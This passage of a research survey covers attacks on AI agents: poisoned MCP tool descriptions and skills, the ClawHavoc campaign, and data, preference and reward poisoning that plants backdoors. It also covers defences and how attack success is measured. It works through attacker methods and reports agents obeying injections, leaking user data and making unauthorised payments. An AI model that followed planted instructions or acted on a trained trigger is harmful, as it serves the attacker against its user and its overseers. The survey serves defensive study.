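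Nobody seems to have measured rug pulls on a large scale. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, notes that the main formal account of the attack includes no large-scale empirical study. Shaikh and Montaruli include rug pulls among their 25 classes of attack but give no separate success rate for them. There is little reason to expect a model to respond differently to a changed description than to one that was malicious from the start. The important unknowns are how often suppliers' tools turn malicious and how often anyone notices.

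All the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested request the list of tools at most once per session, so a changed description would normally take effect in the next session. The frameworks could compare the new description with the old one at that point, but none of them does.

### Skills that bring their own instructions

Agents can save their own skills, and users can install skills that other people have written. An installable skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, which are small programs the agent can run. At the start of a session, the agent sees only the skill's name, location and short description. It opens the full instructions when it judges the skill relevant.

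Developers can tell the model that nothing in an email is a command, but they can't do this with a skill, because the user installed it for the agent to follow. If Mallory publishes an invoicing skill with ten sensible steps and adds an eleventh that uploads a copy of each invoice to her server, the model has to work out which instruction doesn't belong.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill-Inject* with 23 skills and two kinds of planted instruction. Obvious instructions, such as to delete the user's files, are never acceptable. Contextual ones, such as to back up documents to an outside server, may be fine in one company and cause a data leak in another. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the model developers' own coding products.

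The table gives results for the obvious instructions. For the last column, the researchers tried each instruction at five places in the skill's file and counted a success if any of them worked. The two columns use different subsets of attacks and different judging models, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
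| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these. Sonnet 4.5 did much worse here than in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tools (46.3 against 14.5 per cent), which would be expected if instructions hidden among other instructions are harder to spot. But Haiku 4.5 did slightly better here (8.5 against 12.5 per cent), so the comparison doesn't show that skills are always more dangerous than tools.

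Agents carried out the contextual instructions 41 to 79 per cent of the time when they had no policy to follow. Some of these cases may not be failures, since an agent given a backup procedure and no reason to doubt it may be right to follow it. Agents failed more clearly when the system prompt warned that such an action broke the rules. Averaged over three models, they still went ahead 26.1 per cent of the time, and 43.7 per cent when the attacker could also write one sentence of the skill's short description. That sentence is in the system prompt from the start, like the description of an MCP tool.

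Moving the harmful action into a script raised the attack success rate from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for contextual instructions and from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for obvious ones. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it. An agent that does this may not detect that it is serving someone other than the user, since its plan contains only the step "run the backup script" and the harmful action is inside the script.

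### Attacks and flaws outside the laboratory

In February 2026 the security company Koi disclosed ClawHavoc, an attack campaign in ClawHub, the main store for OpenClaw skills. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later raised the count to 824 as the store grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy CERT, another team, attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. The attackers chose names close to those of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. These tactics influenced the people who choose skills, much as Shi and colleagues' descriptions influence a model.

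Whether ClawHavoc corrupted an agent's objective depends on the skill. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a main campaign in which fake error messages persuaded users to paste in commands that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers deceived the user and didn't need to change the agent's goal. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes skills that directed agents to find credentials on the user's computer and send them out. An agent that followed those directions was carrying out an added task for the attacker. The two accounts can both be right because ClawHavoc involved hundreds of skills, but the skill totals don't show how many agents were hijacked.

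*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a separate scan of a historical copy of ClawHub, in which researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand. Some of these installed malware or sent out data. The count is raised by republished copies, which were counted separately, and lowered because the researchers had no time to review everything their scanner had flagged. Here too, a skill's effect on the agent depends on where the harmful part is. A written instruction to send out data gives the agent a new task, while malware inside a routine script does not change its goal.

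*MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program for connecting agents to remote MCP servers. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer when the software connected to it. The model doesn't need to read or decide anything, so this is an ordinary software vulnerability and doesn't corrupt the agent's objective. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a working reproduction, which demonstrates the weakness but isn't evidence of an actual theft.

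### What the tool-specific remedies leave open

The simplest remedy for rug pulls is to pin the version. When the user approves a tool, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the text changes:

h = hash(name, description, schema)

At each later connection it computes the hash again and, if the result differs from h, refuses the tool or asks the user. This would stop Mallory's changed description, but not a description that was already malicious when the user approved it, or a change to her code. *MCP-38* (2026) lists several such code changes, including a backdoor behind an unchanged interface and a malicious version of software the tool depends on. Pinning the code as well would help for a tool on the user's own computer, but the user can't check what is running on Mallory's server. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that a server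 might roll a tool back to an older version with known weaknesses. Software that accepted any previously approved hash would allow this.

A digital signature on the description confirms who published it and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against tampering with an honest supplier's tool in transit. But Mallory can sign her own description, and if she takes over a supplier she may get its signing key too. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that current MCP software can't check whether a server's claims about itself are true. TRUSTDESC, a proposed defence described in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), discards the supplier's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. Mallory's false rule about supplier accounts would disappear, since nothing in a currency converter's code corresponds to it. The method needs the code, though, which most users of a remote tool don't have.

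Software can also scan tool descriptions for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only recommended another tool from the same server, which is normal in documentation. Many of the attacks it missed were worded as company policy or written in another language, and some weren't in the description at all. The framework Pydantic AI has a simpler defense, which is to refuse to load two tools with the same name. This alone blocked the 14 scenarios in which the attacker had copied a legitimate tool's name, but an attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by choosing a different name.

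Reviewing a skill store is harder, partly because it holds too many skills to read by hand. *Context Matters* (2026) counted 238,180 different skills across several marketplaces. Automated review isn't yet good enough to replace people. In *SkillJect* (2026), four skill scanners judged skills correctly only 53.1 to 65.0 per cent of the time when the attacker had hidden the harmful operation in an accompanying file. Schmotz and colleagues got better results using language models as reviewers. The models approved 88 to 99 per cent of clean skills and caught most of the poisoned ones, but most of the models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the company's policy expressly allowed. A store can't know every company's policy, so it can't settle cases that depend on one.

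Narrow permissions limit the damage whether or not anyone detects the attack. An invoicing skill that can't read password files can't send them to Mallory. But *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that many of ClawHub's software-engineering skills lacked clearly constrained instructions or reasonable permission requirements. Restricting the malicious tool's permissions also doesn't help when the agent does the harm with a legitimate tool. Mallory's converter needs no permission to move money, because the assistant already has the bank's transfer tool.

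The operator could restrict the transfer tool, for example to accounts the user has paid before. That would block Mallory's account whatever the converter's description contained. It would also block the payment for Alice's first invoice until a person approved it. Some frameworks, such as Agno, can already ask the user to confirm a call, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the user then sees the action and not the text that caused it. The request to approve 400 euros for Alice would look normal unless the user compared the account number with one that Alice had given them directly.

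Researchers and developers also disagree about who should provide these protections. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the software running the agent should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, because an attacker would control any notice that a tool had changed. LangChain, the most widely used of the frameworks, replied that its library should pass on tool information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible for one piece of software, and a library that silently rewrote descriptions would cause other problems. But the user who installs Mallory's converter uses all the pieces together, and unless the operator adds a check, only the model's judgement protects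 Alice's money from Mallory's false rule.

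## How can a corrupted training signal install an attacker's goal?

Suppose the operator has checked everything the assistant reads. The mailbox holds only Alice's real invoice, the memory store is clean, and the tools work correctly, but the assistant still pays Mallory. If Mallory influenced its training, the cause is in the model's weights, and a method that traces an action back to a passage in the context would find at most a trigger. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase on the invoice that only Mallory knows is significant.

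*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same distinction for older systems. An attacker who alters an agent's training changes its policy (the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation), while one who alters what a trained agent perceives can cause a bad action without changing the policy.

### What a model learns from

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage gives an attacker something different to alter.

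| Stage | What training makes more likely | What an attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next word in a very large body of text | Web pages and other documents that the developer collects |
| Demonstrations | The recorded action in the recorded situation | The records, or the websites and tools used while making them |
| Preference labels | The response that raters preferred | The labels, or the prompts that produce the responses |
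| Rewards | Attempts that scored above average | The scores, the tasks, or the environment in which the model practises |

Demonstrations for an agent are usually traces, step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. A developer can use preference labels to train a separate model that predicts the raters' choices, then use its predictions as rewards, or can use the labels to adjust the agent's model directly.

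Rewards work less directly than demonstrations, because nobody shows the model what to do. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, describe a common method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt i receives a reward r_i. Training then raises or lowers the probability of that attempt according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

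If two of eight attempts to pay Alice earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the failures have an advantage of −0.58. If Mallory can choose which attempts earn the 1, she controls what the model learns to do without writing any examples of it. Backdoors are also hard to remove because the formula can't lower the probability of something the model never does during training.

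### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a formal definition. A corrupt-reward decision process consists of

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, Ṙ, C⟩

where S is a set of states, A a set of actions and 𝓡 a set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. T gives the probability of reaching each state after each action. Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, and C is a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

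R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The agent should collect as much true reward (Ṙ) as possible, but it sees only the observed reward (R̂). Most of the paper's examples are accidents, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The definition applies equally to attacks. If Mallory chooses the corruption function C, the state in which the agent has paid her can have a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1.

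Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can't solve this problem without some assumption about the corruption. For every world with true reward Ṙ, there is a mirror world whose true reward is 1 − Ṙ and whose corruption function produces exactly the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Regret is the true reward an agent misses compared with one that knew the real situation. The mirror argument gives

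worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

A record of high rewards for paying Mallory could mean that the user wants to pay her, or that she tampered with the record. The agent can't tell which by collecting more rewards from the same source.

Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which only a few states are corrupt, yet an agent does almost as badly as possible even if it treats the observed reward merely as evidence of the true one. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's reward is inflated. If the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states, and at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among observations from more than 2q states gives the true reward, so three observations are enough when one state is corrupt.

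This gives developers a reason to have several independent sources judge the same behaviour. That safeguard fails if Mallory controls most of the judges or one source they all rely on. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an algorithm can also find the corrupt states if the corruption is "spiky" enough. An attacker therefore has good reason to avoid spikes and change the rewards as little as possible.

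### The smallest change that makes Mallory's plan the best one

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out how small the change can be. Let R̄ be the original reward function, R the poisoned one and π† the policy that the attacker wants the agent to follow. Let ρ(π, R) be the average reward per step that policy π earns under R in the long run. The attacker's problem is to

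minimise ‖R − R̄‖_p

subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every other policy π

The expression being minimised measures the size of the change. With p = 1 it is the sum of all the changes, and with p = ∞ it is the largest single change. The margin ε makes the attacker's policy clearly the best, so that the agent doesn't choose another that is almost as good.

In a task with one state and two actions, an agent earns a reward of 1 for paying Alice and 0 for paying Mallory. Mallory wants the reward for paying her to be at least 0.1 higher than the reward for paying Alice. To keep the largest change as small as possible, she lowers the reward for paying Alice to 0.45 and raises the reward for paying herself to 0.55. Each reward changes by 0.55, and an agent that maximises reward now pays Mallory every time.

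Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution. It is also easy to compute, because the attacker only has to compare π† with policies that differ from it in one state. How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how much lower π† scores than those policies under the honest rewards. In the example it scores 1 lower, or 1.1 with the margin, and the paper's bounds put the largest change between half of that and all of it. Mallory's solution reaches the lower bound.

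The attack can require even less tampering if the agent learns as it acts. The attacker lowers the reward only when the agent departs from π†. As the agent learns, it departs less often, and the average amount of tampering per step falls towards zero. An auditor who sampled only the later rewards would find few altered ones.

The attacker can also change how the environment responds to actions, though this is harder and sometimes impossible. In a simulation with four states, this attack had no solution once the margin exceeded 0.85, while changing the rewards always worked.

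These results assume that the attacker knows the whole environment and that the agent will find an optimal or near-optimal policy. Language-model training guarantees neither. The theorem shows that an attacker who controls the rewards determines the agent's plan, but it doesn't establish how many poisoned examples it takes to mislead a real model.

### Why a trigger needs so few labels

A small calculation with preference labels shows why the number can be low. Suppose raters compare two responses to an invoice with a new account number. In response A the assistant checks the account number with the user, and in response B it pays at once. Honest raters prefer A in 80 per cent of comparisons. Mallory wants B so that her forged invoices are paid.

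If Mallory's labels make up a share p of the data and all favour B, the share favouring A is 0.8(1 − p). To bring this below one half she needs

0.8(1 − p) < 0.5, so p > 0.375

The attacker has to supply more than 37.5 per cent of all the labels. If there are 10,000 honestly labelled comparisons, she has to add more than 6,000 labels.

Now suppose she only wants B when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in just 10 of the honest comparisons. Raters preferred A in 8 of them. If Mallory adds 250 comparisons that contain the phrase and favour B, the share favouring A when the phrase is present is

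8 / (10 + 250) ≈ 3 per cent

Across all the data, A's share falls only from 80 to 78 per cent, so a developer who checked the average would see almost no change. But a model that matched these labels would nearly always pay at once when it saw the phrase.

The calculation assumes that the other 9,990 honest comparisons do not affect how the model fits the triggered cases. A real model uses the same weights for both, so the honest comparisons may pull its triggered behaviour back towards A, or the poisoned ones may spoil its ordinary behaviour. Experiments are needed to show how far the assumption holds.

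### The 250-document result

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

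Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. This evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. That fits the preference example, where adding honest comparisons without the phrase doesn't change the 3 per cent.

The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it without further training, but the result is little evidence of whether 250 documents could teach an agent to redirect payments. They also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned samples again largely determined whether the attack worked.

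Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments come closer to a change of purpose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. But they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

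### Poisoned traces

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor into small open models that made the agent call a tool that sent the user's private information to the attacker's server. They fine-tuned the models on traces from two benchmarks, τ-Bench (customer service with tools) and WebArena (tasks on websites), and added traces in which a trigger led to the malicious call.

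On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 raised the attack success rate to only 1 per cent, and 100 raised it to 97 per cent. The agents completed as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so tracking performance would not have revealed the attack. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, a 3-billion-parameter model made the malicious call 47 per cent of the time, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters made it over 99 per cent of the time.

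The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. On WebArena, with 5 per cent of the data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for a random string of the same length. Raising the poisoned share to 25 per cent increased the random string's success rate to 59 per cent but hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Models evidently don't fit every trigger separately, contrary to what the preference example assumes, though they come close when the trigger is natural language.

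An attacker may not need access to the training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on traces of a strong "teacher" model working in real or simulated environments. Boisvert and colleagues planted an injection where the teacher would read it, either in a tool's output or in hidden parts of web pages. When the teacher obeyed, the malicious call became part of its trace, as an example of correct behavior for the student to learn. On WebArena, 1,242 poisoned traces reached the training set even though two other models had checked the traces for quality.

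Training raised the rate at which the student obeyed the same injection from 17 to 100 per cent on τ-Bench and from 41 to 92 per cent on WebArena. The trigger in this experiment was the injection itself, so the attacker's text was still in the agent's context when it acted. The attack is therefore a hybrid of corrupted training and ordinary prompt injection.

### Poisoning by thumbs-up

Some developers also train on the votes that users give to a model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user and can't write the model's answers, only ask questions and vote. The attacker words a prompt so that the model gives either a true answer or a chosen false one, with roughly equal probability, and votes for the false one. The even odds matter because a vote can't reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives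 changes the model very little.

With votes like these, the researchers got models to assert made-up facts, write insecure code and repeat false financial news. The attack used no trigger, and the false answers carried over to ordinary questions from other users. The researchers first gave themselves direct access to the training data to see how much preference training could achieve. With 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000, the model chose the false answer in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 per cent of open ones. Those figures are an upper bound on what a user who can only vote could achieve.

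The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and a lone user of a popular assistant would supply far less than a tenth of the feedback. That small share may limit the user's influence on some subjects more than others. The made-up facts included an imaginary animal, which no honest user had voted on. If Mallory wanted to change how the assistant handles all invoices, many honest votes would count against hers, as in the 37.5 per cent case. It would be easier for her to change how the assistant handles a supplier that few people ask about.

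A false fact learned this way is false evidence stored in the model's weights and, like the forged invoice, it doesn't give the agent a new goal.

### Poisoned practice

By 2026, researchers had begun attacking the tasks and environments in which models practise. Guo and colleagues targeted training in which a program checks the answers to mathematics, science or coding problems. They left the checking program unchanged and added 200 poisoned tasks in which the model could earn the reward only if it also complied with a harmful request. After training on mathematics tasks that included the poisoned ones, Qwen2.5-7B produced harmful answers 67 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, against 16 per cent for a copy trained only on clean tasks. The two models had similar mathematics scores.

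A checker that grades accurately can therefore still give a corrupt signal. In Everitt's terms, the observed reward measured whether the answer was correct, and the attacker had arranged for correct answers to come with something harmful. The training used single questions, not an agent's work with tools. The backdoor removed the model's refusals, but whoever typed the trigger still chose the request.

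Work on robots comes closer to a poisoned environment. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most earlier backdoors in reinforcement learning existed only in simulation. One of those, SleeperNets, inspects completed practice runs and chooses which states and rewards to alter before the agent learns from them. The 2026 study used printed triggers on a real TurtleBot3 robot, where the attacker could change what the camera saw but not the other sensor readings. It shows that such backdoors can work outside a simulator, but results from a wheeled robot are weak evidence about an assistant that pays invoices.

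### When is a backdoor a goal?

Mallory's backdoor might be a reflex, so that the agent calls the transfer tool with her account number whenever the phrase appears. Or it might be a goal, so that the phrase makes the agent try to get money to her. If t is the trigger, o what the agent observes, a† the trained action and g the outcome the attacker wants, the rules are

fixed response: if t is in o, take action a†

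trained goal: if t is in o, take whichever available action makes g most likely

Training on examples of a transfer can teach an agent either a reflex to make that transfer or a goal of sending the money. Both produce the same transfer in the training examples, so success on similar examples can't distinguish them. Disabling the transfer tool stops the reflex, but an agent with the goal would look for another way to send the money.

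To find out which rule the agent follows, a tester has to change the circumstances:

- New situations. The phrase appears while the agent is booking a trip, with payment tools that were absent from its training. A fixed response should fail if its tool is missing, while a goal could carry over.
- Obstacles. The bank rejects Mallory's account. An agent with a reflex might repeat the call or return to the user's task. An agent with a goal would work around the rejection, perhaps by splitting the payment.
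- Several routes. The tester removes the transfer tool but leaves one for buying gift cards. If the agent sends Mallory a gift card, its behaviour is hard to explain as a reflex.
- An outcome already achieved. The records show that Mallory has her money. An agent with a reflex pays again, and an agent that only wanted her to have that sum has no reason to.

Each test needs a clean copy of the agent for comparison, because ordinary agents also retry failed calls. The tester would also have to confirm that Mallory's training examples didn't include every route, because a large enough collection of reflexes can look like a goal. In practice, such a collection may be nearly as dangerous as a goal.

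Nobody seems to have run this set of tests on a backdoored agent, and the existing experiments offer only hints. Making a model output gibberish doesn't serve any outcome. Boisvert and colleagues found that a backdoor installed with retail tasks still worked on airline tasks, but the agent made the same kind of call in both. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made that call with the attacker's address, so leaking the data another way would have counted as a failure. They also trained a separate agent to visit the attacker's website when triggered, which it did 69 per cent of the time. This shows that an attacker can install different responses, but not that one backdoor will lead an agent to find different means to the same end.

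Guo's backdoor worked on kinds of harmful request that weren't in its training, so its effect was broader than a fixed response. But an agent that has stopped refusing isn't pursuing any particular outcome. On present evidence, these backdoors are better described as trained responses than as trained goals. The tests used small models, though, and a more capable agent that learned from varied examples might well generalise further.

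### Filtering, detection and retraining

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences deal with injection, while poisoning gets comparatively little attention. The best evidence on training-specific defences for agents comes from Boisvert and colleagues, who tested several against their own attacks.

Four models built to detect unsafe content, used to filter the data before training, caught at most 8 per cent of the directly poisoned traces. The one that caught the most also flagged over half of the clean τ-Bench traces, apparently because customer-service conversations contain addresses and card numbers. Malicious traces look like ordinary work, so they are hard to detect with a filter that has no information about where the agent may send each kind of data.

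Filtering worked better when the trace contained an obvious injection. AprielGuard, one of the four, caught 69 per cent of the poisoned WebArena traces without flagging any clean ones, which would have left about 380 poisoned traces in the training set. In the researchers' other WebArena tests, the attack needed at least 225 poisoned examples to have any effect, and with 454 it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. They did not retrain a model on the filtered data, so it's uncertain how well the attack would have worked after filtering. Its success rate rose sharply past certain thresholds in these experiments, so a filter that removes two thirds of the poisoned examples may greatly weaken the attack or have no effect on it.

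A developer can also look for the backdoor in the finished model. Watch the Weights, a detector, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's and flags tasks that activate the changes unusually. It flagged every attacked task, but also 97 per cent of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. If one task in a hundred contained the trigger, only about 1 per cent of the τ-Bench alarms would be genuine, which is no better than picking tasks at random. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data they used to teach the detector what was normal. The detector might do better with data closer to the agent's real work, but a developer who downloads a model often lacks such data.

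Retraining on clean data is the obvious remedy, but studies conflict on how well it works. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. Those agents had learned from data that was 25 or 50 per cent poisoned, far more than a real attacker is likely to manage. An older study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), found that backdoors could survive safety training, and Souly and colleagues cite its finding that they were more likely to persist in larger models. That study did not introduce its backdoors during pretraining, so it doesn't establish what happens to a backdoor learned from web text at that stage.

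Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoor, even though only 5 per cent of the starting model's training data was poisoned this time. Boisvert and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99 per cent. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent never made the malicious call and never lost any reward for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have leaked a customer's data without losing reward, because the reward depended only on whether it completed the task.

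In the preference example, a developer who knew the trigger could restore the majority for checking the account number by adding 245 correct labels on invoices containing Mallory's phrase. Under the same assumption, a million more honest comparisons on invoices without the phrase would have no effect.

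## What do attack success rates count, and how often are current agents taken over?

An attack success rate usually comes from a yes-or-no check on a finished run, such as AgentDojo's check of whether money has moved. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, define the check as a function of the whole run τ, meaning everything the agent read and did. With M for Mallory's objective and U for the user's task,

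M(τ) = 1 if the run achieves the attacker's objective, otherwise 0

U(τ) = 1 if the run completes the user's task, otherwise 0

attack success rate = (M(τ₁) + … + M(τₙ)) / n

where n is the number of attacked runs. This is the outcome criterion. Its great advantage is that two researchers who check the same bank records will get the same answer. But the same values of M and U can result from very different behaviour:

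| M | U | What the assistant may have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Paid Alice and then Mallory |
| 1 | 0 | Ignored the invoice and emptied the account, or put Mallory's account number in Alice's payment |
| 0 | 1 | Ignored Mallory's text, or paid Alice and then tried a second transfer that the bank rejected |
| 0 | 0 | Stopped work at the suspicious email, or tried to pay only Mallory and mistyped her account number |

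An assistant that adopts Mallory's goal but mistypes her account number scores M = 0, the same as one that never obeyed her, so the criterion doesn't count that takeover. The attack success rate also adds the first two rows together, so it doesn't distinguish an assistant that does both tasks from one that abandons the user's.

Researchers can partly fix the second problem by also reporting the share of attacked runs in which U = 1, which He and colleagues call utility under attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) shows why this is useful with an example from the same study. A filter called PromptGuard discarded any document it flagged. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own method, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19 per cent of the users' tasks.

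Two separate averages don't show how often the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's. If the attack success rate is a and utility under attack is u, the share of runs with both outcomes can be anything from max(0, a + u − 1) to min(a, u). With a = 10 per cent and u = 60 per cent, that share is between 0 and 10 per cent. Researchers could remove the uncertainty by publishing the four counts in the table.

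M can also equal 1 without any attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's current flagship model, includes workplace tests made difficult by ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had a 38.0 per cent rate of unauthorised transactions, and Astra had 6.8 per cent. Few agents would pay Mallory's exact account by accident, but an agent could meet a looser objective, such as "an email leaves the company", without being attacked, so tests that use such an objective need a comparison with runs that contain no attack.

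### Trying and succeeding

WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, scores an agent separately for starting to follow the attacker and for completing the attacker's task. The two are related by

P(attack succeeds) = P(agent tries) × P(agent succeeds | it tries)

If the assistant starts to pay Mallory in 40 runs out of 100 and completes the payment in 10, the attack success rate under the outcome criterion is 10 per cent, even though Mallory redirected the assistant in 40 per cent of runs. An agent that often fails to finish tasks therefore looks safer than it is. A later model might obey injections no more often and still have a higher attack success rate, because it is better at finishing what it starts.

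In role-spoofing tests by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 obeyed forged requests just under 30 per cent of the time. It carried out the same tasks about as often when the user openly asked for them, so the low rate is not evidence that it resisted the forgery.

It can be hard to decide what counts as an attempt to carry out an attacker's instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent working on a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged in 27 per cent and followed them in none. If engaging with the board counted as an attempt, Astra would look compromised in over a quarter of runs. OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages aren't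 estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use.

Another approach is to test a single decision. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, freeze an agent at one step, insert an attack into its context, and score the model's next output from 0 to 1 for how close it comes to what the attacker wanted. This let them compare 34 models without building a complete agent for each. However, an agent may recover from one bad decision before it sends any money, or the attacker may need several bad decisions in a row, so an average score of 0.3 doesn't mean that the attacker takes over 30 per cent of runs.

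### Breaks in the record of a run

Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, in *Agent-Fence* (2026), look for violations throughout the run instead of only at the end. They record the agent's messages, plans, tool calls and memory entries, and apply five tests to this trace:

- Unauthorised tool invocation. The agent uses a tool it isn't allowed to use, or exceeds its budget.
- Unsafe tool argument. It gives a permitted tool a forbidden value, such as an account outside an approved list.
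- Wrong-principal action. It gives somebody's words more authority than they have, for example by treating Mallory's email as an order from the user.
- State or objective integrity violation. It stores a changed goal or a forbidden instruction, or its plan shows that it has replaced its objective without authorisation.
- Attack-linked task deviation. It gives a wrong answer or unsuitable evidence, and the trace shows that the attacker's content led it there.

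A run counts as a security break if it fails any of the five tests. The objective integrity test comes closest to detecting a change in the working objective. If the assistant writes "send the balance to Mallory" into its plan, it fails this test even if the bank then rejects the transfer, so the test detects a takeover that the outcome criterion misses.

But the test depends on the agent leaving such a record. An assistant that simply fills in Mallory's account number may fail only the test for unsafe arguments. The other tests can also count cases where the goal never changed. An assistant that pays a forged invoice has deviated from its task because of the attacker's content, but it is still trying to pay Alice.

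Objective integrity violations made up 31 per cent of all breaks in the experiments, not 31 per cent of all runs. Two reviewers independently assigned each label that required judgement. On a sample of a fifth of the data, their agreement scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that people can apply the definitions fairly consistently.

The study's break rates are less useful, partly because all the main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an old open model, on question-answering tasks. The results also conflict, since the exposure table marks direct prompt injection as causing breaks in at least 30 per cent of runs for all eight agent designs, but the average given in the text for the same attack is below 20 per cent.

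### Rates for current models

Several developers now publish results from the same outside tester, the security company Gray Swan. It runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer's graphical interface. The attackers aim to cause serious harm, such as stolen data, a compromised system or an unauthorised payment. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built the arena for these competitions with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers, and held rounds from late 2025 to August 2026.

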